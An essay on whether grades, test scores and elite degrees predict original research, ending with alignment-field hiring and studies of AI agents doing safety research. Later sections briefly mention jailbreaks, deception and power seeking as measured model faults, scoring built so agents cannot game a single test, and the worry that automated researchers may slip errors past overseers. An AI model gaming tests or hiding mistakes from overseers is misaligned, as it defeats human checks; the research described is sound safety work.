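People who argue that straight-A students lack originality often cite two American studies. The psychologist Adam Grant used both in an op-ed, and HotAir published a shortened version as *What straight-A students get wrong* (2018).

The first is a study Donald MacKinnon ran at the University of California, Berkeley, around 1960. He compared some of the most creative architects in the country with others who were competent but less original. According to MacKinnon, the creative ones had averaged about a B in college. They could get an A in a course that interested them, but were "quite willing to do no work at all" in one that didn't.

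The creative architects' B average is hard to interpret because the passage Grant quotes gives no average for the less creative ones. American colleges gave far fewer A's when these men were students than they do now, so a B may have been a respectable result. Their grades were also uneven, and a student with A's in design and C's in the rest has shown much more about where her talent lies than one with B's in everything. But MacKinnon was describing the recollections and records of only 40 architects, and many people with uneven grades are not especially creative.

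The second study, by Karen Arnold and Terry Denny, began with 81 students, 46 women and 35 men, who graduated first or second in their class from high schools across Illinois in 1981. *Losing the Leaders* (Arnold, 1995) reports that they did very well at college, with a grade average of 3.6. Arnold says they had broad interests, worked exceptionally hard, and were able and willing to work within the rules of established systems such as schools. In her view, they didn't fit the stereotype of the grind or the one-sided genius.

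At 32, the high school valedictorians in Arnold's study were accountants, doctors, lawyers, engineers, professors and nurses, and one was a farmer. "They're not mold-breakers," Arnold said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Study Tracks Success of High School Valedictorians*. She called them the best of the mainstream and said they had never put all their passion into a single area. She also thought perseverance and focus had contributed more to their grades than IQ had.

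Arnold's is the closest description of the excellent sheep in this literature, and she based it on fourteen years of repeated interviews with the same people. But it can't show that top students are less likely than others to do something extraordinary, because she followed only valedictorians and her group was too small. Suppose that one person in 10,000 eventually transforms a field, and that valedictorians are 100 times as likely as other people to do it. Among 81 valedictorians we would expect 0.8 such people, with about a 44 percent chance of none. The valedictorians were also only 32 at the end of the fourteen years, and most scientists who transform a field do it later.

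Arnold's interviews point to some reasons, other than a lack of originality, why able people end up in ordinary careers. One woman with nearly straight A's in agronomy planned to work for a seed company until a professor asked which graduate school she was going to. She hadn't thought of going, but she did, and published her thesis. Arnold noticed that few professors took this kind of interest, because people assume that gifted students can look after themselves. By the second year of college, women in the group had also begun to lower their estimates of their own intelligence, even though they were still getting very good grades.

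Valedictorians as a group also differ from elite-college students. Every high school has one, including schools that send nobody to Harvard, and finishing top of the class at a small rural school takes diligence and fairly good ability. So the study is mainly about people selected by grades rather than by hard tests.

### Following the very able

The best-known study that began with tests is the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley founded at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. Pinker cites it against the idea that high scorers are dull. Stanley gave 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, which most students take at 17. Very able and extraordinarily able children would all get full marks on an ordinary school test, but a test that is much too hard for most children their age can distinguish between them.

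Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow reported in 2008 on 1,586 of these children more than 25 years later. All had been in the top 1 percent in ability. Among people with the same highest degree (bachelor's, master's or doctorate), those with higher mathematics scores before the age of 13 were more likely to have at least one patent or scientific publication. In an earlier paper, the same researchers found that people who were relatively stronger in mathematics were more likely to get patents, while those who were relatively stronger verbally were more likely to publish novels.

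These results are evidence against the threshold hypothesis, since everyone in the study was far above an IQ of 120 and higher scores still went with more achievement. The study also avoids the main weakness of Hooton's, because Stanley chose the children long before anyone knew who would succeed. Comparing people with the same level of degree removes only some of the effect of education, because a child who scores very highly may get into a better doctoral programme, where it is easier to publish. Having one patent or paper is also weak evidence of originality.

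*Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) followed all 4,710 people who last competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. The Olympiad is a yearly contest for secondary-school students, who compete in national teams of up to six. It has six very difficult problems, each worth seven points. The average score was 16 out of 42, so the test was hard enough to distinguish among very strong students.

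Even in this group, higher scorers went on to do more in mathematics. Comparing people from the same country and year, Agarwal and Gaule found that each extra point was associated with 2.6 percent more publications, 4.3 percent more citations and a one percentage point higher chance of a mathematics PhD. The chance of a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, rose by 0.03 percentage points, which is not small relative to the 0.2 percent of all contestants who won one. Points on the hardest problems predicted later success better than points on the easier ones.

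Agarwal and Gaule also found that, among people with a mathematics PhD, an Olympiad gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as a graduate of one of the ten best mathematics departments, which include Princeton, Harvard and Cambridge. This may be the most useful comparison in the literature for a recruiter, because it shows that a test result at 17 or 18 predicted the prize far better than a doctorate from a famous university did. The exact ratio is uncertain, because only about nine of the 4,710 contestants won a Fields Medal, and one or two more or fewer would have changed it a good deal.

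An Olympiad is still a strange measure of originality. Agarwal and Gaule point out that contestants know each problem has a solution, have only a few hours to find it, and can't consult books or colleagues. A researcher often has to decide what the problem is. The forum post *Great Mathematicians on Math Competitions and “Genius”* quotes the mathematician Goro Shimura as saying that young people who are serious about mathematics "will lose nothing by ignoring" the contest. He may be right about any given student, but in Agarwal and Gaule's data, contestants who do well are more likely to do important mathematics later. Agarwal and Gaule accept that some people may excel at research without scoring well in such contests or liking them. About 78 percent of the contestants did not take a PhD in mathematics.

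It is also unclear how far the result applies outside mathematics. No other subject has a school contest so close to the work of its professionals, and proofs are unusually easy to judge on their merits. A test of problem-solving would probably predict success less well in subjects where success depends more on choosing questions or persuading people that a question matters.

### The laureates Terman missed

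People usually answer studies like these with a story about Lewis Terman, the Stanford psychologist who developed the best-known American IQ test. In the 1920s he selected about 1,500 Californian children with very high IQs and followed them for the rest of his life. None of them won a Nobel Prize. But as the blog post *Are Creative Geniuses Born or Made?* recounts, his team tested and turned down a boy named William Shockley, who later shared the physics prize for the transistor. People who tell the story often add that the team also turned down Luis Alvarez, another future physics laureate.

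The lack of laureates in Terman's group is very weak evidence against his test, because even an extremely good test could select 1,500 children without including a future laureate. If one person in 500,000 in that generation won a Nobel Prize in science, and the children Terman selected were 100 times as likely as others to win one, we would expect 0.3 laureates in the group, and there would be none about three times out of four.

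Terman's failure to pick the two boys is also less surprising than it seems. Suppose a childhood test correlates 0.75 with adult ability. Adults three standard deviations above average, equivalent to an IQ of 145, would have scored about 134 on average as children, because an imperfect test tends to place extreme people closer to the middle. Only about one in four of them would have reached a cutoff of 140, so Terman's method was bound to miss most of the people he was looking for. His group could be very rich in future scientists and still have poor coverage of them, in the sense used earlier for colleges.

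So the story is a good argument against using a single childhood score to rule people out, but it gives almost no reason to think the children who passed were less original than the ones who failed. The same blog post says Terman's group produced nearly 2,000 scientific papers, nearly all of them written by a small number of men. It presents this as a disappointment, but most of the group never became scientists, and a few people write a large share of the papers in any group of scientists.

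*Intellect and Motive in Scientific Inventors* (MacKinnon, 1962) provides better evidence that intelligence tests do little to identify who is creative within a profession. It compares groups of adults on a difficult verbal test that Terman had written. Terman's gifted children averaged 137 as adults. The 40 creative architects averaged 113, about the same as research scientists in industry and a little below graduate students. Twenty creative writers averaged 156. The test suits writers better than architects, but the architects were plainly successful at something it didn't measure.

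He also reports on 45 scientists at three electronics and missile companies, whom Harrison Gough and Donald Woodworth had studied. Twenty-seven had a patent, had applied for one or had reported an invention to their employer, and 18 had done none of these. Measured ability was effectively the same in both groups, with an average score of 119 for the inventors and 117 for the others.

A score can also mislead when the test subtracts points for wrong answers. One hobby inventor whom MacKinnon tested held 11 patents, more than anyone else in the study, but scored only 6. He had given 87 right answers and guessed freely on the rest. Among the 14 hobbyists, those who made more errors per question answered tended to have invented more (a correlation of 0.49), while among the company inventors the correlation was slightly negative. MacKinnon thought that a man who isn't embarrassed to be wrong on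 a test might also be willing to try many things in his workshop.

This result is only suggestive because it comes from 14 people, and MacKinnon warns that his samples were small and included no truly great inventors. Still, a test that deducts points for wrong guesses partly measures caution, and recruiters who want people to try unlikely ideas might prefer a test without that penalty.

### What creative scientists are like

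Personality may separate the inventors from their colleagues if ability doesn't. The psychologist Gregory Feist combined several decades of research on personality and creativity in a 1998 meta-analysis. He sorted the traits measured by many questionnaires into the Big Five and made three comparisons: scientists with non-scientists, more creative scientists with less creative ones, and artists with non-artists.

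Feist concluded that creative people are in general more open to experience, more independent, more doubtful of norms, more self-confident and more ambitious. They are also more introverted, dominant, hostile and impulsive. The largest differences were in openness, conscientiousness, self-acceptance, hostility and impulsivity. But most of the differences were well below one standard deviation, so plenty of creative scientists are agreeable.

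Scientists were more conscientious than other people, and artists were less so. This matters for the argument about grades because teachers reward conscientiousness more than any other trait. Selecting on grades might therefore be a problem for someone hiring painters. For someone hiring scientists, it helps by favouring careful and persistent people, even if it reveals little about which of them will be original.

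Dominance and hostility are more of a problem. Harvard's training casebook treats arrogance as a reason to hesitate, and Feist's results suggest that a college that rejects difficult people will also reject somewhat more than its share of creative ones. This effect is easy to exaggerate, because in many such studies colleagues or experts judged who was creative, and they may have mistaken confidence for talent. Psychologists also usually gave the questionnaires to adults who had already succeeded or failed, so success could have made the creative group more self-assured. Few of the studies compared people of similar ability.

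The company scientists in MacKinnon's paper did have equal ability scores, and the inventors among them don't look much like loners. Gough and Woodworth had sorted the scientists into eight types by how they described their own way of working. A third of the 27 inventors were "initiators", who produce ideas quickly and regard themselves as good team members, compared with only one of the 18 non-inventors. Observers described the initiators as efficient and well organised. The most common type among the non-inventors was the "zealot", a driven and curious researcher who doesn't get on easily with others. Seven of them were zealots, compared with four of the inventors.

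The creative architects were very different. Architectural Record reports that they pursued their own vision whatever anyone thought of it, and ruled out teamwork because they thought it would lower their standards. So the personality that goes with original work seems to depend on the kind of work. Someone developing electronics in a company needs more cooperation from other people than an architect with his own practice does.

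Thomas Kuhn, who published *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* the same year, wrote a comment on MacKinnon's paper. As a historian, he had long believed that scientists and inventors are often "profoundly different types" who flourish in different circumstances, and he saw strong evidence for this in MacKinnon's results. MacKinnon suspected that many of the non-inventors, who cared about theory and mathematical elegance, would have been happier at a university. If so, counting patents would have made the more theoretical people look uncreative.

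### Who writes novel papers

Patents, prizes and other people's opinions are slow and partial measures of originality. Over the past decade, researchers have tried to measure it from the text of papers and the citations between them, which lets them study millions of scientists at once. Several of their results suggest that people outside the elite do more novel work, but the results depend heavily on how researchers define "novel".

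In *The Diversity–Innovation Paradox in Science* (2020), Bas Hofstra and his colleagues studied about 1.2 million people who received American doctorates between 1977 and 2015. They extracted the main concepts from each thesis and counted the pairs of concepts that no earlier thesis had linked. Students whose sex or race was underrepresented in their field introduced more new links. But later theses took up those links less often, and these students' careers benefited less from equally influential ideas.

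In *The prominent and heterogeneous gender disparities in scientific novelty*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024) defined novelty differently and found what looks like the reverse. By their measure, women's theses were less novel than men's, particularly at universities outside the top tier. They examined 279,424 American doctoral theses in biomedicine. For each thesis, they listed the biological terms in the title and abstract, used a language model to capture how the terms' meanings are related, and calculated the share of pairs that were rare combinations. A thesis with ten terms has 45 pairs, so nine rare ones would give it a score of 0.2.

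Both findings could be true. Women are much less of a minority in biomedicine than in physics, and Hofstra studied people who were rare in their own field. A thesis can also introduce many new links because it covers many topics, while the share of rare pairs doesn't rise with length in the same way. But a reader who knew only one of the two studies would form a confident belief about women and original research that depended on the formula used to measure originality.

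Both formulas also leave out usefulness, which is the other half of originality. A combination of concepts may be new only because it seemed too unpromising for anyone to try. Hofstra's team dealt with this by checking whether later theses used the new links. This is a sensible test of usefulness, but it is affected by prestige, since others are more likely to read and build on a student's thesis if she is at a famous department and has a well-connected adviser.

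*Climbing the Ivory Tower* (2024), by Ran Abramitzky and co-authors, traces the family backgrounds of American academics over seven decades. People from poorer families were severely underrepresented, especially at elite universities. Those who became academics published about as much on average as their colleagues, but they were more likely to publish nothing and more likely to have outstanding publication records. They also introduced more new scientific concepts but received fewer citations, awards and Nobel nominations.

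The academics from poor families probably differed from the rest in other ways, which weakens the support this finding gives to recruiters who want to look beyond privileged students. If it is harder for a poor child to become a professor, the ones who manage it must be unusually talented or determined, and may have been the most original children in their neighbourhoods. Abramitzky and his colleagues had no early test scores to check this. The finding still counts against the idea that the people elite institutions favour have all the ideas, and the lower recognition given to academics from poor families suggests that studies relying on prizes understate what outsiders contribute.

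### Famous authors and disruptive papers

The most direct study of prestige and originality, *The golden cage of science* (Zhang, Bi and Zhou, October 2026), analysed 5.3 million articles published in eight subjects between 1990 and 2010. It compared each article's first author, who usually does most of the work, with its last author, who usually supervises. It measured prestige with the h-index. An author has an h-index of 20 if 20 of her papers have at least 20 citations each.

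They wanted to know whether an article was disruptive, meaning that later researchers treated it as a fresh start instead of as one more step in an existing line of work. To calculate the disruption index, one sorts later papers into three groups. Some cite the article but none of the works in its reference list (call their number *i*). Some cite both the article and at least one of its references (*j*). The rest cite the references but ignore the article (*k*). The index is then

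D = (*i* − *j*) / (*i* + *j* + *k*)

and runs from −1 to 1. If 30 later papers cite only the article, 10 cite it along with its references and 60 cite only the references, D is 0.2.

Articles were most disruptive, and least cited, when the first and last authors had about the same prestige. As the gap widened, the average disruption score fell from about 0.013 to −0.002 and the median number of citations rose from 10 to 38. The pattern was similar in small and large teams and in different subjects. Prestige also mattered when there was no gap: articles with both authors in the top 5 percent by h-index had a median of 48 citations and slightly negative disruption, while those with both in the bottom 30 percent had a median of 9 citations and the highest disruption of any combination.

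Zhang and colleagues suspect that a student who depends on a powerful supervisor for money and attention will follow the supervisor's agenda, but they say they can't show it. Established researchers may also take on projects that extend their earlier work, and students who want to extend existing work may choose established supervisors. A critic of elite institutions therefore can't use the finding as proof that famous supervisors turn bright students into cautious ones. The researchers also found that most of the pattern follows from the two authors' separate levels of prestige, with the gap between them adding a smaller amount. They have no information on anyone's ability or on which college anyone attended.

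They found that papers written jointly by a very prestigious researcher and a little-known one ranked about 4 percentage points better for disruption when the prestigious one was first author. Perhaps experienced scientists have more unusual ideas when they do the work themselves than when they direct it.

All this assumes that the disruption index measures disruption, and critics have good reasons to doubt it. If an article has no references in the database, *j* and *k* are both zero, and it gets the maximum score of 1 once anyone cites it. An author who ignores the relevant literature can look disruptive for the same reason. Such gaps may be more common in articles by obscure authors, which would explain some of the pattern that Zhang and colleagues report. However, the researchers tried several other versions of the index, including one that leaves out self-citations, and found the same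 shape each time.

Most of the public argument is about a different claim, that science as a whole is becoming less disruptive. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported this in Nature in 2023. Holst and his co-authors replied that the decline comes from papers with no recorded references, which are more common in older data. Petersen and his co-authors found that, after statistical controls, the trend from 1995 to 2015 was hardly more than noise.

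*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has since listed 105 studies of the question. Its authors include all three from the Nature paper. The large majority of the studies found a decline, including some that used the wording of patents, the features of cars or recordings of Brazilian music instead of citations. Wu, Wu and colleagues say that Park's team found a significant decline even with Holst's data and method, and that Petersen's team had left out papers with fewer than ten references or more than 1,000 citations, which may have removed some of the most disruptive ones.

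The defenders seem to have the stronger case, but an index can follow a real trend over 80 years and still be a poor guide to whether a particular scientist is original, which is what matters for recruiting. About 30 percent of the articles in the October study had scores within 0.001 of zero, so the index is almost uninformative for a great many papers. One study in the inventory, covering 647,000 physics papers, does bear on individuals. It found that newcomers write more disruptive papers, while the field relies more and more on established elites.

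Citations are an even worse measure for this purpose, because they depend so much on where a person works. *Global training and the collaborative structure of elite U.S. science* (Yan, Ni and Zheng, 2026) compared American academics who had trained abroad with those who had trained at home. On average, those trained abroad each produced 0.09 more papers a year that were among the 1 percent most cited. Among people at the same institution, in the same field, year and rank, the gap fell to 0.004. Nearly all of the apparent advantage came from working at strong institutions and in fields that produce many highly cited papers. Comparing the citations of Harvard graduates with those of others would have the same problem, since a Harvard degree helps people get jobs at places where papers attract attention.

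### Reading a CV

Marks, test scores and the name of a college predict different things, even though they usually appear together on a CV.

Good marks show that a person can master work set by others and keep going when it is dull, and Feist's results suggest that scientists need some of that. Among plausible researchers, small differences in marks seem to mean very little; in McClelland's example, the best and worst researchers both had B− averages. A recruiter would learn more from how a student's marks vary across courses. A student with top marks in the three hardest mathematics courses and poor marks in everything else resembles MacKinnon's architects more than Arnold's valedictorians, and a recruiter who required a high average would reject her.

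Hard tests in the relevant subject have the best record of the three. They distinguish between people at the top, where school marks are all the same, and the Olympiad results suggest that the hardest questions are the most informative. Most of their errors, like Terman's, are low scores for people who later do original work. A brilliant result is therefore a good reason to look closely at someone, but a mediocre one is a weak reason to rule her out, particularly if the test was short, long ago or in another subject.

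The name of the college has the least direct evidence as a predictor of original work. None of these studies shows whether it predicts such work among equally able people. As a sign of ability, it adds little to a good test result, and it also reflects opportunity. Among Olympiad contestants with the same score, those from low-income countries were about half as likely as those from rich ones to get a PhD from a top mathematics department. They also published 34 percent less and received 56 percent fewer citations. Someone who recruited by university name would overlook many of them, and their lower citation counts would then make the universities' choices look correct.

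Hooton suggests giving candidates for research posts some unfamiliar data to analyse or a new problem to solve, and looking at their undergraduate research projects. He thinks recruiters who did that could almost ignore degree grades. None of the possible supervisors he met had ever given him a problem to take away and work on.

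## Does AI alignment need unconventional researchers?

Hooton's suggestion that employers give candidates a new problem to take away and work on only works if the employer has a good problem to give. In some parts of alignment, nobody is sure what the good problems are. A researcher there has to choose the question, invent the concepts and keep going for years with little to show. Schools don't give marks for any of that, so if elite students are as attached to marks as the critics say, they should be badly suited to this work.

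### Work that nobody has set

Much of the field argues about its direction on an online forum called LessWrong. A commenter there, aysja, listed the traits researchers need when a field has no settled methods. They must judge for themselves what makes sense, form new concepts and connect small details to the whole problem. They must also notice when they are confused, have "quite a lot of willingness to remain confused", and believe that better ideas exist even though nobody has found them. Aysja's examples are Darwin and Einstein, who went for years without publishable results on their main questions. Aysja doubts that the hard parts of alignment require a physics postdoc's kind of intelligence, and thinks what is scarce is this combination of traits.

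*Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, by a researcher who writes as TsviBT, turns a similar list into instructions. It tells newcomers to assume that they already defer to other people on many important questions, work out which ones, and start doubting those views. When they think of a design for a safe AI system, they should look for the fundamental reason it can't work, and do this five or ten times as often as they otherwise would. TsviBT recommends reading little beyond the less mathematical writings on alignment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, because TsviBT thinks the field hasn't even stated its problems well.

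TsviBT also warns against candidates who ask "what even is alignment?" because that is the easiest assumption to question and asking spares them from learning what others have found out. A recruiter looking for rebels might easily hire them. TsviBT had about ten years' experience with the problem but explicitly offers all this advice without evidence.

Darwin and Einstein are weak evidence too, since nobody counts the people who stayed confused for ten years and produced nothing. Neither man worked in isolation, either. Darwin sent at least 7,591 letters and Einstein more than 14,500, though it isn't clear how many were about science.

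The founders of other technical fields look fairly conventional, judging by their credentials. Alonzo Church was a professor at Princeton when he helped to create the theory of computation in the 1930s. John von Neumann was an established mathematician when he and the economist Oskar Morgenstern wrote the book that founded game theory. Alan Turing was very young, but he was at Cambridge. AI safety is more of an exception, because students and young people without academic standing did much of the early work around 2000. The comparison is biased, because people with university posts find it easier to publish and get credit. A professorship also doesn't make someone a conformist. But the examples suggest that people with excellent credentials can come up with a new field's founding ideas.

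### Wentworth's postmortem

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, published a postmortem of the field on LessWrong in December 2024. He had hoped that the field would settle on good methods and then speed up. Instead, he thought it had settled on easy problems over the ones it needed to solve.

He explains this partly by who stays in the field. In his example, Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. Bob spends the same months on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue with each other and a person judges. Alice comes to understand why her problem is hard, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical work on governance. Bob gets some toy results and feels that he is making progress, so he continues, and funders keep paying him. His results are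 easy to see, but it is hard to measure whether he or Alice has made AI safer.

A hypothetical example shows how much attrition could matter. Suppose 100 newcomers divide evenly between hard and easy problems, and each year 60 percent of those on hard problems give up, compared with 20 percent of those on easy ones. After three years, about 3 people would still be working on hard problems and 26 on easy ones. If recruiters instead brought in 80 people drawn to hard problems and 20 drawn to easy ones, about 5 of the first group and 10 of the second would remain, so most of the unconventional recruits would still have left. This sorting would happen inside the field, wherever the newcomers had gone to college.

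Wentworth thinks newcomers drift towards easy problems even without pressure from funders. When someone finally sees what makes a problem hard, she may realise within seconds that she has no idea how to begin. She flinches, turns to a related problem she does know how to start, and thinks of reasons for the choice afterwards.

Deresiewicz would probably call this fear of failure, but Wentworth attributes it to a lack of technical tools. He says people usually start on a hard problem by noticing that it resembles something they already understand and borrowing the tools that work there, so someone with few tools doesn't know where to start. He describes the field's recruits as "pretty standard STEM majors from pretty standard schools" and wants people at the level of a physics postdoc.

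Wentworth shares the complaint of elite colleges' critics that clever people choose safe work, but he wants more technical selection rather than less. A physics postdoc has completed a doctoral programme and won a competitive job, and at both stages someone judged her on visible output. When aysja objected, Wentworth replied that he wanted physicists mainly because they know a lot of applied mathematics, and that people could learn most of it on their own if they stayed motivated. Another participant found aysja's view appealing but distrusted that appeal because they had seen no promising work from anyone who wasn't visibly very clever.

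Even a physicist who wants to work on alignment may not know how to enter the field. A PhD student in field theory replied to the post, saying the only route they knew was to apply to MATS, a programme in Berkeley that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors. They feared it would lead them to the research Wentworth was complaining about.

In the example of Alice and Bob, Wentworth also assumes that Alice was right to think her problem was hopeless and that Bob's progress was an illusion, which his opponents dispute. Theorists have shown that proposals like debate can fail in the worst case, but that doesn't prove that a messy combination of partly reliable methods would fail in practice. If Bob's toy results are a real start on the problem, the funders are right to back him.

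### Dull work that turned out to matter

The researcher Leo Gao made a broader defence of incremental work. He compared Wentworth with the older language researchers who insisted that neural networks only imitated the surface of language and had made no progress on meaning, a position that became harder to hold as the networks improved. Gao argued that most work in any field is bad, but the field can still progress. Wentworth accepted this but said that in alignment the bad work is also the most popular. He thought most results from work on current models would no longer be relevant once somebody solved the rest of the problem.

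Gao replied that popularity had been a poor guide in AI as well. For a long time researchers looked down on simply making models bigger, because the idea wasn't novel. Many academics disliked GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and the paper that measured how performance improves with scale went almost unnoticed when it came out.

His history supports selecting for independence of mind, but not for novelty. The people who scaled up models ignored what their colleagues admired and did repetitive work that looked unimaginative. A recruiter who selected for striking new ideas might have passed over them. The two men also disagreed less than they appeared to. Wentworth said interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, might well be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seemed to have.

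Thomas Kwa, another researcher, thinks people who call alignment preparadigmatic have misread Kuhn. Wentworth had advised researchers in such a field to spend a lot of effort explaining their ways of thinking to one another, as a step towards a shared paradigm. Kwa replies that, according to Kuhn, a paradigm wins by solving a few problems that the whole group already regards as urgent. He suggests that researchers ask people in rival camps which problems matter to them, and then solve one.

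If Kwa is right, the field needs people who can produce results that impress colleagues with quite different views. That takes talent, but also a willingness to listen and to finish things, which elite students are supposed to have. The weak point in his advice is that someone who thinks experiments on current models reveal almost nothing about much more capable ones won't be impressed by any such experiment. The theoretical results that would impress her may look useless to everyone else.

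Researchers who don't defer to outsiders may still defer to one another. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) pioneered agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal agent would reason and act, largely outside universities. One researcher it had supported replied to Wentworth that MIRI had made solid contributions but had also become something of an echo chamber and, out of hubris, paid too little attention to earlier research.

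### Iterators, connectors and amplifiers

Employers in the field mostly want qualities other than unconventionality. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), by yams, Jones and colleagues at MATS, draws on interviews with 31 people, including senior researchers, leaders of organisations and funders, and sorts researchers into three types.

| Type | What they do | How to recognise one | Demand in 2024 |
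|---|---|---|---|
| Iterator | Runs many experiments quickly and learns from the results | Past output, and speed on coding tests | High almost everywhere |
| Connector | Uses original theory to decide which experiments are worth running | Weeks of conversation with several experts | Low, except for people with a strong record |
| Amplifier | Manages people and projects, and communicates | Management experience | High at growing organisations |

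Connectors most closely resemble the original thinkers that critics say elite colleges lack. Most small organisations formed around one connector's idea and have no use for another connector. Funders of independent researchers preferred proposals on a few existing directions to proposals on many new ones. One interviewee, asked whether an organisation could use another person with big ideas, said the ideas would have to be really good because the field already has plenty of "idea guys". MATS was also getting more applications from aspiring connectors than the job market could absorb.

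So in 2024 the field had enough people who wanted to be original, though it may not have had enough who were good at it. Hiring managers report what their teams need for their present work, and a team built on one person's idea will rarely advertise for someone to replace that idea. If Wentworth is right about funding, low demand for connectors is a symptom of the problem he describes. His opponents could reply that demand is low because most speculative agendas lead nowhere, and the interviews are consistent with either explanation.

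Yams and colleagues also describe good connectors as people who know the literature well and have a network of people they regularly argue with, not as loners. Connectors who build an elaborate theory but never make it understandable to others tend to be rejected and then stop contributing.

Several interviewees thought that people with vision and research taste tend to be unwilling to compromise. This may be true of people in general, but the pattern could also be an example of Berkson's paradox, because people with neither vision nor a willingness to compromise are unlikely to get far enough to meet a hiring manager.

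Demand seems to be changing. MATS interviewed 23 more people in the last quarter of 2025. Technical teams still wanted iterators, but most technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the routine experiments. They described research taste, the ability to pick promising directions and set priorities without guidance, as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to cultivate. Ryan Kidd of MATS drew a different conclusion for recruiting, telling the podcast Into AI Safety that the easiest improvement is to look for more amplifiers.

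### Problems with a score

As of late 2026, different parts of alignment are at very different stages. Work on the measurable faults of current models, such as flattery, deception and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards), looks much like a mature science in Kuhn's sense, because researchers share public tests and mostly agree on what would count as an improvement.

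AI agents can now do much of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents work on ten such failures, one at a time. Five agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel. Each read the literature, proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

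Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five tests of the same fault. For each test, they measured how much the method had closed the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one, then took the geometric mean across the tests. A method that closed half the gap on three tests and none on a fourth therefore scored zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by exploiting a single test. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten faults, the leading method improved the model on a further test that the agents had never seen.

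For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each proposing a method. They covered seven of the ten faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at the leading AI companies might have had stronger ideas.

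A second experiment is more relevant to the value of original people. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from a human researcher's idea and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well.

The agents' ideas were hardly original. Ninety-eight percent of their methods for reducing sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes, trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which was already the dominant approach in the literature. How widely the agents explored had no clear relation to how well they did. When Chen and colleagues made two agents submit only ideas that another model judged novel, the novelty rating of the winning method rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The human ideas were rated 36 and 41, respectively. In open-ended audits, the more novel method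 did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

On problems like these, an employer would therefore gain little from someone with unusual ideas, and perhaps not much from an ordinary iterator either.

### Problems without one

Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to faults that researchers can already measure, since an agent needs a test to improve on. They contrast their ten faults with eliciting latent knowledge (Alice's problem) and with scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on work that people can't easily check themselves. They also cite Bowkis and others, who argue that automated researchers can be dangerous on such tasks because people may misjudge the work and miss mistakes.

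The LessWrong post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) adds another problem that is hard to quantify: whether a safety technique will keep working on more capable models. This is close to Wentworth's test for useful work. TsviBT would go further and include basic questions such as what values are. In a comment on the advice post, TsviBT compares the field to ancient Greeks who want to reach the moon. In this analogy, most current research is like making better naked-eye sketches of the moon, some interpretability is like learning to grind lenses, and agent foundations is like mathematics that might lead to calculus after a very long time.

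Researchers agree to a considerable extent on which topics to study. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a detailed list, including evaluating systems, assessing the risk of losing control of them, and verifying that they work as specified. But a paradigm also requires agreement on what good work looks like, and researchers can agree on a list of topics without it, as physicians in 1700 could have agreed on a list of diseases.

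*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides some evidence on how much of that agreement exists. Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for safety experiments and asked experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each group of proposals separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement by how often researchers from different pairs preferred the same proposal.

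Estimated agreement was 53 percent before the discussion, hardly better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. After the discussion, agreement was 68 percent among preferences that researchers held with strong confidence. It reached 77 percent only when Baig and colleagues also restricted the comparison to proposals whose scores differed by at least two points.

Some of the early disagreement came from mundane causes, such as misreading a proposal, and researchers might agree more about proposals written by people, which probably vary more in quality than those from a single model. But these proposals were for experiments, the part of the field that is supposed to be settled. When experts initially disagree this much, a funder who relies on one reviewer's quick opinion is choosing almost at random between proposals of similar quality, and an unconventional proposal may lose out through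 bad luck as much as through prejudice.

### Can AI models judge ideas?

Baig and colleagues kept the 92 pairs of proposals on which people agreed most and asked AI models to pick the better one in each. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choice in about 55 pairs (60 percent), compared with the 46 expected from guessing. No other model did reliably better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best on general tests of AI agents.

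With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the ranking of models means little. The comparison with people also has problems. The 77 percent comes from having a different researcher score each proposal, not from having one person compare two side by side. A commenter on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the model had used little computation and couldn't search the web. Both models and people might do considerably better with time to investigate.

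Results from other tests depend on which part of research they examine. *TasteVal* (2026) gives models a fixed research problem, and the best model now designs better experiments than the test's human experts. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compares models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than he had but mostly failed to choose better questions.

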